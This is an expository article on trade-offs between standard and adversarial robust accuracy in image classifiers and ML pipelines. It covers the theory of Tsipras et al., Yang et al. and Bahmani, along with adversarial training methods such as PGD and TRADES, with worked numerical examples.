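# Trade-offs between accuracy and robustness when a machine-learning model is optimised for one pipeline stage and used in another

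## Accuracy, robustness and the stages of a machine-learning pipeline

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Most models go through several rounds of training, often run by different teams, before they are used. Many then become part of a larger system in which other models supply their inputs or process their outputs. At each stage, somebody tests a few candidate versions and keeps the one with the best score.

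The model version that performs best at one pipeline stage can be the wrong choice for the next. One well-studied reason is that some ways of making an image classifier more accurate also make it easier to fool with small changes to the image. Other reasons have little to do with such changes. The test may have measured the wrong quality, or an earlier model's errors may have carried through to later ones. Only some of these problems are trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, and the remedies differ.

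### Standard, robust and out-of-distribution accuracy

Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. If a phone app sorts 1,000 holiday photographs and puts 940 in the correct album, its standard accuracy is 94%. The developers must keep the test photographs out of training, because a model can memorise the photographs it is trained on.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may change each input within a fixed limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Suppose a sign classifier gets 960 of 1,000 unaltered photographs right, but only 400 when an attacker may slightly change the pixels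 in each. Its standard accuracy is 96% and its robust accuracy is 40%.

The limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). For a classifier f and n test inputs x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use comes to this:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

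‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In most work on images, it is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, which should be too little to alter what the picture shows. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger and harder collection. Some tests instead measure the overall length of the change, with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A robust accuracy therefore means little without both the budget and the measure.

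The words "for every change" make this a demanding standard, because a single change that causes an error counts as a failure. Leaving the input unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly because there are far too many possible changes to check. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause errors on some of those inputs, so published figures are upper bounds. Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, runs four different attacks on each model to keep the bound tight. It also scores models on blurred and noisy pictures, but averages the results over the kinds of damage. This is a much milder test than a search for the worst case, and the two scores are not comparable.

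Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from the training data, without an attacker being involved. Such a difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to spot tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested it on slides from another. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new slides from the training hospitals (in-distribution accuracy) and 70.3% on slides from the other hospital. Earlier work on similar slides attributed most of the variation between hospitals to staining.

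The 23-point drop calls for a little caution, because results varied by 5 or 6 points between training runs and the unfamiliar hospital's slides might have been harder for any model. Koh and colleagues say it is cleaner to keep the test slides fixed and change the training data, but this takes more labelled data from the new site than people usually have. They also warn that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. For example, a model that copes with artificially corrupted images can still fail on photographs from a different source.

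### Two kinds of pipeline

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps that change one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence for large general-purpose models and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different steps.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and call the general-purpose result a base model. The training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

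Fine-tuning continues training a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images or worked solutions to mathematics problems, to improve its performance in that domain.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training procedure scores them, rewarding good ones and penalising bad ones so that the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like the good ones. The score can come from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known answer, or from a reward model, a second model that is typically trained on human preferences to score outputs.

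Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Language models conventionally use 16 bits per weight, and using 4 bits instead makes a model up to four times smaller, as *QTALE* (2026) notes. Models are usually quantised to make them cheaper and faster to run, with as little loss of ability as possible.

A serving pipeline is a chain or network of models that process the same input, with some models using the output of others. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) represents it as a graph in which each model is a point, arrows run from each model to those that use its output, and no path leads back to its start. In the paper's driving example, an upstream model estimates the distance to everything in the camera image, and a downstream pedestrian detector uses those estimates. Systems built around language models have the same structure, with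 search engines and code interpreters among the parts. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls them "compound AI systems". One example is ChatGPT, which combines several models with content processing and web access.

The two kinds of pipeline overlap, because every model in a serving pipeline comes from a training pipeline. In both kinds, developers use a stage metric to judge a model at its own stage and an end-to-end metric to judge the whole pipeline on its final task. For the depth model, the stage metric might be the average error in metres, and the end-to-end metric might be the share of pedestrians that the car detects in time.

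### What changes between tuning and use

A model that did well at its own stage can meet three kinds of change afterwards.

The model may receive different inputs, as in the cases of the new hospital and the attacker. This can also happen, less obviously, inside a serving pipeline. When engineers replace an upstream model, everything downstream starts to receive different inputs, even though the photographs or sentences entering the system have not changed.

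A model's weights may differ between pipeline stages. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change them on purpose, and quantisation changes them as a side effect of saving memory. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows how uneven the effect of quantisation can be. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, while its peak memory use fell from 148.2 to 53.6 gigabytes. An 8-bit version of the same model scored only 65.1%, despite keeping more bits than the 4-bit version, so the method of rounding evidently matters as well as the number of bits. Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy a model must lose at very low precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) cites some work that found almost no loss and other work that found substantial losses below 6 bits.

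Finally, the model's outputs may serve another purpose. A depth model with a small average error may still blur the outline of a person at the kerb, which hardly affects the average but matters a great deal for detection. A reward model may be good at picking the better of two answers, but the pipeline uses it to steer the training of another model.

### Trade-off, mismatch and error propagation

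An accuracy-robustness trade-off exists when raising one lowers the other within the same model. The strict sense of "trade-off" comes from optimisation with several goals. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, call a solution Pareto-optimal if no goal can improve without a loss on at least one other. By that standard, finding one model that is more accurate and another that is more robust does not establish a trade-off, because a third model might match the better score on both. A claim of a trade-off must therefore cover all the models that one could train with the available data and methods. Vassilev makes this claim without reservation in a set of NIST slides, which state that no system can maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness and that organisations must decide their priorities for each use.

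Stage mismatch occurs when a better score on one stage's metric goes with a worse result at a later stage. For example, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that the language model with the best mathematics scores after fine-tuning was typically not the best after reinforcement learning. In principle, developers don't have to sacrifice anything to avoid this. They chose the wrong model because they used the wrong metric, and a metric that predicted the later result would have led them to a better model.

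Error propagation is the passing of mistakes from one model to the next. If a customer orders fifteen chairs and a speech recogniser outputs "fifty", a translation model can translate "fifty" correctly into French and the order will still be wrong. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Optimas* for language-model systems, where misreading a question leads to irrelevant search results and then to tool calls with bad inputs. These cases involve no conflict between goals, since a more accurate speech recogniser, for example, would also make the translated order more accurate.

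So only the accuracy-robustness trade-off is a trade-off in the strict sense. A pipeline can have all three problems at once, but an engineer can often tell them apart. If an error came from upstream, giving the downstream model the correct intermediate answer by hand will remove it. If the stage metric and the end-to-end metric rank the candidates differently, there is a mismatch. A trade-off is the hardest to confirm because it depends on models that nobody has trained yet.

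### A worked example

Take the sign classifier from above as model A, with 96% standard and 40% robust accuracy, and set beside it a model B with 92% and 70%. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed. If all mistakes count equally, the overall accuracy in per cent is

- model A: 96(1 − q) + 40q = 96 − 56q
- model B: 92(1 − q) + 70q = 92 − 22q

The two are equal when 4 = 34q, so q = 4/34, or about 11.8%. The 34 is the sum of A's 4-point lead on clean inputs and B's 30-point lead on perturbed ones.

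| Share of inputs perturbed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| 11.8% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 81.0% |

When developers choose between the models, the test set is usually clean, so q is zero and A scores higher. A remains the right choice for cataloguing a city's own archive of street photographs. But when the same two models are used on pictures from a public upload form, and a fifth of the users tamper with theirs, B is better by almost three points.

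The break-even point falls to 4/304, about 1.3%, if a mistake on a perturbed sign is ten times as serious as one on a clean sign. The 40% and 70% figures assume deliberate attacks, each aimed at the model in use, and would be far too pessimistic for ordinary blur or bad weather.

Figures for real models are similar in kind. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It was trained adversarially, meaning on inputs altered to maximise its loss within the budget. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. If attacks always defeat the ordinary model, the robust model is more accurate overall once more than about 7.3% of inputs are perturbed. This threshold is higher if the ordinary model has any resistance to attacks.

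### Why teams tune the stages separately

It is often impossible to remedy this by tuning every stage together for the final result. Joint training uses the final error to adjust every weight in the chain, so each part must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its settings produces a small, computable change in its output. Search engines and decision trees are not differentiable, and Lee and colleagues attribute the need for special optimisation methods to such parts. Wu, Guo and colleagues add several practical obstacles. An outside cloud provider may own one of the models. Some models need retraining every few hours, which is not feasible for a large language model, and thousands of other models may depend on a single upstream model.

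Cost and organisation also separate the steps of a training pipeline. Kang and colleagues report that companies often give fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to different teams, each with its own metric, and that tuning the two steps together is prohibitively expensive. Their study followed hundreds of fairly small models through both steps and took more than a million hours of processor time.

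Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe "undeclared consumers", systems at a large company that read a model's predictions from a log file without its owners' knowledge. They also describe how a model that has adapted to a badly calibrated input signal can suddenly get worse when the signal's owners correct it without notice. Retraining may repair such damage, but Wu, Guo and colleagues also identify self-defeating improvements, in which the upstream model's own test loss falls but a downstream model gets worse even after retraining.

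## Why the most accurate classifier can be the easiest to fool

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that an attacker could tend to fool the more accurate ones with smaller changes to the image. On one of the paper's fitted curves, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third of the size needed for a model with 60%. This may be because a model sensitive enough to tell similar dog breeds apart also reacts to small, meaningless changes.

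*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a strict trade-off can exist, which a comparison of 18 existing models can't do. The paper constructs an artificial task in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool, regardless of its design or the amount of training data.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier has to work out the label from d + 1 numbers, called features:

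- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features each follow N(ηy, 1), a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, independently of one another.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. The mean of a single weak feature is only a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, so its sign matches the label about 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 weak features cancels most of their noise. The average still has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or 1/30. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

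Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, which is 2η. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from every weak feature when the label is +1 and adds 0.2 when it is −1. This moves the mean of their average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the accuracy falls to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because its value is +1 or −1 and reversing it would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

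| Largest change per feature | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 0.13% | 95% |

The average is the better choice up to a budget of about 0.045. Even at a budget of 0.2, each change is only a fifth the size of the ordinary noise in a weak feature. The attack works because all 900 changes push in the same direction, so averaging cancels the noise but not the changes.

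The most accurate classifier possible for this task, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, picks the most probable label for every input. It does this by adding the strong feature, suitably weighted, to the weak ones. Its accuracy is 99.95% on clean inputs, but the same attack reduces it to about 0.6%.

### Why no classifier escapes

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier for this task. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most

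p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The 19 can be worked out from 1,000 clean inputs. The strong feature is right in 950 of them and wrong in 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes ten mistakes, and its robustness is highest if all ten fall among the 50, which makes it wrong on a fifth of those 50 inputs.

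Then the attacker alters all 1,000 inputs. In an altered input from the 950, the strong feature points to the true label and the weak features point to the opposite one. A clean input of the opposite label looks the same when its strong feature is wrong, so the classifier can't distinguish the two, and an answer that is wrong for one is right for the other. The classifier was wrong on a fifth of the 50 clean inputs, so it is right on a fifth of the 950 altered ones, which is 190. The altered inputs from the 50 look like clean inputs from the 950, but with the opposite label. The classifier made no mistakes on those clean inputs, so it now gets all 50 wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 190 in 1,000, or 19%.

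More data or a larger network would not help, because the argument applies to any classifier. It does require that the strong feature is sometimes wrong (with p = 1 there is no conflict) and that the attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other.

The training objective determines which features a model uses. For a standard type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives p for both. They then tested for this pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training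 on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one. The mechanism therefore occurs outside the artificial task, although telling two digits apart with a linear classifier is much simpler than sorting photographs with a deep network.

### How far apart real classes lie

In the artificial task the classes overlap, since any combination of weak features can occur with either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether classes also overlap in common image datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, and searched for the closest pairs with different labels.

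| Dataset | Closest pair within the training images | Closest test and training image | Usual budget | Closest training pair, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. For SVHN, this excluded three of 73,257 images.

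If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and also robust to changes of up to r. An image that an attacker has moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the largest change attackers are usually allowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods.

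Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict that of Tsipras and colleagues, because the first is about data with a gap between the classes and the second is about a task without one. The two papers differ on whether photographs have such a gap, and the distance measurements are weaker evidence for one than they look. Yang and colleagues point out that they measured actual datasets, whereas their theorem concerns everything that the source of the data could produce. With many features, this difference is very large. A dataset sampled from Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task would easily pass the same test, even though their theorem rules out a classifier for that task that is both highly accurate and robust. At a budget of 0.2, the classes would need to be 0.4 apart. The chance that a given pair of examples with opposite labels is closer than that is below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, because all 900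 weak features would have to nearly agree at once, so no dataset of any feasible size would contain such a pair.

Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that the usual perturbations are too small for people to notice. Tsipras and colleagues had already partly answered this argument. People are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models exploit fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, which may be a few points below the best a model can reach.

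Even if an ideal classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates this with a family of artificial data sources. For each source, there is a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can find one with 100% standard accuracy from a sample. These two facts don't imply that an algorithm could also find the robust classifier from the same sample.

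### How limited data can cause the loss

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that learning is indeed the difficulty. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images, so its robustness largely failed to carry over to new images.

Raghunathan and colleagues explain how limited data can also reduce standard accuracy, even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. They use linear regression without noise, where the output is a weighted sum of three input values and the model has to find the weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. When several sets of weights fit the training data, the procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

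Suppose the true values of θ₁ and θ₂ are 1 and 0, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). This example fixes θ₃ but does not constrain the other two weights, so the procedure sets both to zero. A second, correctly labelled example with input (1, 1, 0) adds the constraint θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are ½ and ½. The estimate of θ₁ is now closer to its true value, but the estimate of θ₂ has moved from the correct value of 0 to ½.

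Whether this matters depends on the inputs the model later receives. Suppose the three input values are uncorrelated and average zero, and that the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10. The expected squared error was 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1 before the extra example and is 1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75 after it, so the extra example almost triples the error although it is correct. Here, it increases the error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

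Adversarial training adds examples in much the same way. The altered images have correct labels, but when there is too little data to determine the model's weights, fitting these images can distort its predictions on other inputs. Enough varied data prevents this, because only the true weights fit all the examples.

Raghunathan and colleagues study a remedy called robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data. One first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label many unlabelled inputs. One then trains a second model adversarially on both the original labelled inputs and the newly labelled ones, which keeps its answers close to the ordinary model's. For noiseless linear regression, they prove that this never increases the standard error and that the robust error falls to the level of the standard error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the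 correct answer.

They also tried the method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, with the same unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training clearly beats plain adversarial training on both measures, so plain adversarial training had not reached the limit of what was possible. But the unlabelled images also help the ordinary model. In a like-for-like comparison, the loss of standard accuracy falls from 7.9 points to 4.6, a good improvement but far from the complete elimination in the theorem.

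Yang and colleagues got a similar result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES, an adversarial training method, raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout was less reliable on CIFAR-10, where it made plain adversarial training slightly more accurate but very slightly less robust. Newer robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models, according to Bunzel, but a substantial gap remains.

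Experiments seem to conflict on the effect of more labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, and reduced it as the set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the loss of accuracy shrank with more data, and suggest that it might disappear with an unlimited amount. Both results could be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020) in which the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing if the perturbations are small, but persists if they are large enough to change the correct answer. An experiment on 50,000 images cannot settle which of these applies to photographs.

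### Limits that remain with unlimited data

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, sets limited data aside and asks what is possible for somebody who knows the data source completely. The result covers far more than one artificial task. For any predictor, with squared error or a standard classification loss,

average clean loss + average loss under attack ≥ ⅙ × the larger of S and N

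S is the predictor's input sensitivity, the average squared change in output that an attacker can cause within the budget. N is the label noise, measured by how much two labels for the same input typically differ.

If an attacker can move a model's output a long way, the outputs before and after the attack can't both be close to the same label, so at least one of them must have a large loss. When the loss just counts mistakes, the error rates with and without the attack must add up to at least the share of inputs that lie within the attack budget of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. In the artificial task with a budget of 0.2, this share is 99.87% for the classifier that averages the weak features. Its error rates are 0.13% without the attack and 99.87% with it, which add up to 100%, so the bound is nearly exact.

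Bahmani's assumptions are mild. The loss must satisfy a condition similar to the triangle inequality, and the common losses do. But the paper's title overstates the theorem, because robustness reduces accuracy only if every nearly optimal predictor is sensitive to its input. If the classes are well separated, the nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues has no inputs close to its boundary, and both error rates can be zero without violating the bound. The two results are compatible, and neither establishes whether the best classifier for photographs is sensitive to its input.

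Bahmani's regression example explains why tasks with many inputs are so vulnerable. If the d features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed, robustness to per-feature changes much larger than 1/√d can't be guaranteed. In the artificial task, the per-feature change needed to cause harm shrinks at the same rate, because in both cases the attacker adds up many small changes.

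Robustness may require giving up very little accuracy. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, studied two classes with normally distributed features. The most accurate and the most robust classifier coincide only under a strict symmetry that they consider unimaginable in practice. But when the budget ε is small and the classes are equally common, the loss of standard accuracy is at most proportional to ε², so halving the budget cuts this limit to a quarter. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) likewise includes a theorem that, outside a special case, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy by a fixed amount at any given budget, even with unlimited data. The theorem applies to simplified versions of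 the networks behind language models.

Another suggestion is that the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) attribute this explanation to Nakkiran in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They study classifiers that can take any form, and prove that the boundary of the most robust one lies close to that of the Bayes-optimal one. The distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

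The result of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so greater flexibility can't remove the conflict in their task. Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers, which would imply that the conflict could be avoided using their own theorem. The two results don't contradict each other, because Morris and colleagues assume that the features vary continuously and that one label becomes clearly more probable than the other away from the boundary. The strong feature in the task of Tsipras and colleagues is always +1 or −1, which breaks the first assumption. The guarantee that Morris and colleagues give for finite data also needs too many examples to be practical, roughly ε^(−Cd) for d features and a perturbation budget of ε, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ten features and a budget of 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, and CIFAR-10 images would require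 far more because each has 3,072 pixel values.

### How the definition of robustness changes the answer

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as a mistake. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three definitions. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign. The classifier's answer to the altered picture could count as correct if

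- it matches the label of the original picture ("corrupted-instance" robustness)
- it matches the classifier's own answer to the original picture ("prediction-change" robustness)
- it matches the correct label of the altered picture ("error-region" robustness)

Robust accuracy as researchers usually measure it, and as Tsipras and colleagues use it, follows the original label.

Robustness is trivial to achieve if it is judged only against the classifier's own earlier answer. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. If ten kinds of road sign were equally common, a classifier that always answered "stop" would be 100% robust and 10% accurate.

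Liu also relates this kind of stability to the usual robust accuracy. For two equally common classes and an unbiased classifier with accuracy A, of whose answers a share S stays the same after the perturbation, the formula amounts to

robust accuracy = A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S)

If S is below one half, a more accurate model is less robust. At S = 0.3, for example, raising A from 80% to 90% lowers robust accuracy from 38% to 34%. Above one half there is no trade-off. But the formula holds only if the perturbation is equally likely to change right and wrong answers. That may be a reasonable assumption for random noise, but an attacker tries to change only the right answers.

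The third definition matters most for the artificial task. Liu separates perturbations that change the true class from those that don't, and puts the attack of Tsipras and colleagues among those that do. In a typical attacked example, the strong feature is right and the weak features average −0.1y. Somebody who saw only these values and didn't know about the attack should favour the wrong label at odds of more than three million to one. If the correct answer is whatever the evidence in the altered input favours, the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no mistakes under attack and the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves more generally that there is no trade-off with standard accuracy if robustness is judged against the answers of a Bayes-optimal classifier.

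Several other proposals relax the usual definition of robustness. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues that the usual robust error requires a constant output around each input, even where the true probabilities of the labels change, and so would penalise a model that had learned those probabilities exactly. The paper's alternative requires the output to follow the true probabilities at every point. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a constant answer around an input only as far as an optimal classifier would give one. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also lets the required distance vary from input to input, and describes a classifier that meets the requirement with no loss of standard accuracy.

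*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) discusses a different relaxation, in which harmful changes may exist as long as they are rare. This is often enough for accidental disturbances, which are unlikely to hit one of the rare cases, but it protects much less against someone searching for them.

The definitions that rely on an optimal classifier are hard to apply because nobody has one for photographs. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that, for this reason, its loss can't be estimated directly from a sample of data, and proposes a substitute. These definitions also may not suit the people who rely on the classifier. A car still has to stop at a stop sign when an attacker has altered the sign's picture, even if it may be unfair to blame the classifier for following misleading evidence.

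## What adversarial training costs in ordinary accuracy

Most robust image classifiers come from adversarial training, and they nearly always make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. Estimates of the loss in accuracy range from under 2 percentage points to almost 30, largely because researchers compare robust models against different ordinary models.

### The inner search and the outer update

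Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to minimise the average loss L, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attack:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the training procedure approximates it with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical version for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

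1. Add a random change within the budget to the image.
2. Work out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in that direction.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.

The procedure then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, as ordinary training does on the original. Each update changes the model, so the procedure must search again for the next images. With ten search steps, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

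The loss of accuracy comes from the outer update, which trains the model to give the right label everywhere in a small box around each training image, not only at the image itself. Training therefore reduces the influence of fragile features, including those that help classify clean images. At ε = 0, the box contains only the original image, and the method becomes ordinary training.

Training against larger perturbations can reduce ordinary accuracy with little gain in robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports results for ReBAT, a variant of adversarial training, on a small CIFAR-10 network. Using a larger perturbation budget of 10/255 in the later part of training lowered standard accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised robust accuracy only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

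### Natural error and boundary error

An attacker can succeed on an input in two ways. The model may already misclassify the original, in which case the attacker has nothing to do. Or the model classifies the original correctly, but a change within the budget takes it across the decision boundary. No input belongs to both groups, so Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write

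robust error = natural error + boundary error

The robust error is 100% minus the robust accuracy, and the natural error is 100% minus the standard accuracy. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the earlier worked example with two sign classifiers, model A has a natural error of 4% and a boundary error of 56%, and model B has 8% and 22%. B therefore has 4 points more natural error than A but 34 points less boundary error.

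Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs spread evenly along a line, which they cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that learns every strip has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a strip with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, which is the lowest robust error possible in this example.

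Training can't minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes usually stays the same when the weights move slightly and so gives no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the robust error that consists of two smoother terms, and use it to design the TRADES training method. Its loss for one example is

L(f(x), y) + β × max D(f(x), f(x′)), where the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x

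The first term penalises wrong answers on the original image. The second penalises D, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities differ between the original and the altered image. This pushes the boundary away from the training images. The weight is written as 1/λ in the original paper and as β in later papers. *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D and the recommended β of 6 for CIFAR-10.

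Suppose two models classify photographs of two kinds of sign. For a photograph of a stop sign, model 1 gives "stop" a probability of 90% before the attack and 60% after it, while model 2 gives 80% before and 70% after.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| Divergence D | 0.226 | 0.026 |
| Total loss at β = 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.226 |
| Total loss at β = 6 | 1.463 | 0.378 |

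A low β favours the model that does better on the clean photograph, and a high β favours the steadier one.

The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images. But it rewards only consistency, and in the strips example a very large β leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer.

### Choosing the weight

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

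| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At first, robustness improves with little loss of standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 2. On MNIST, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

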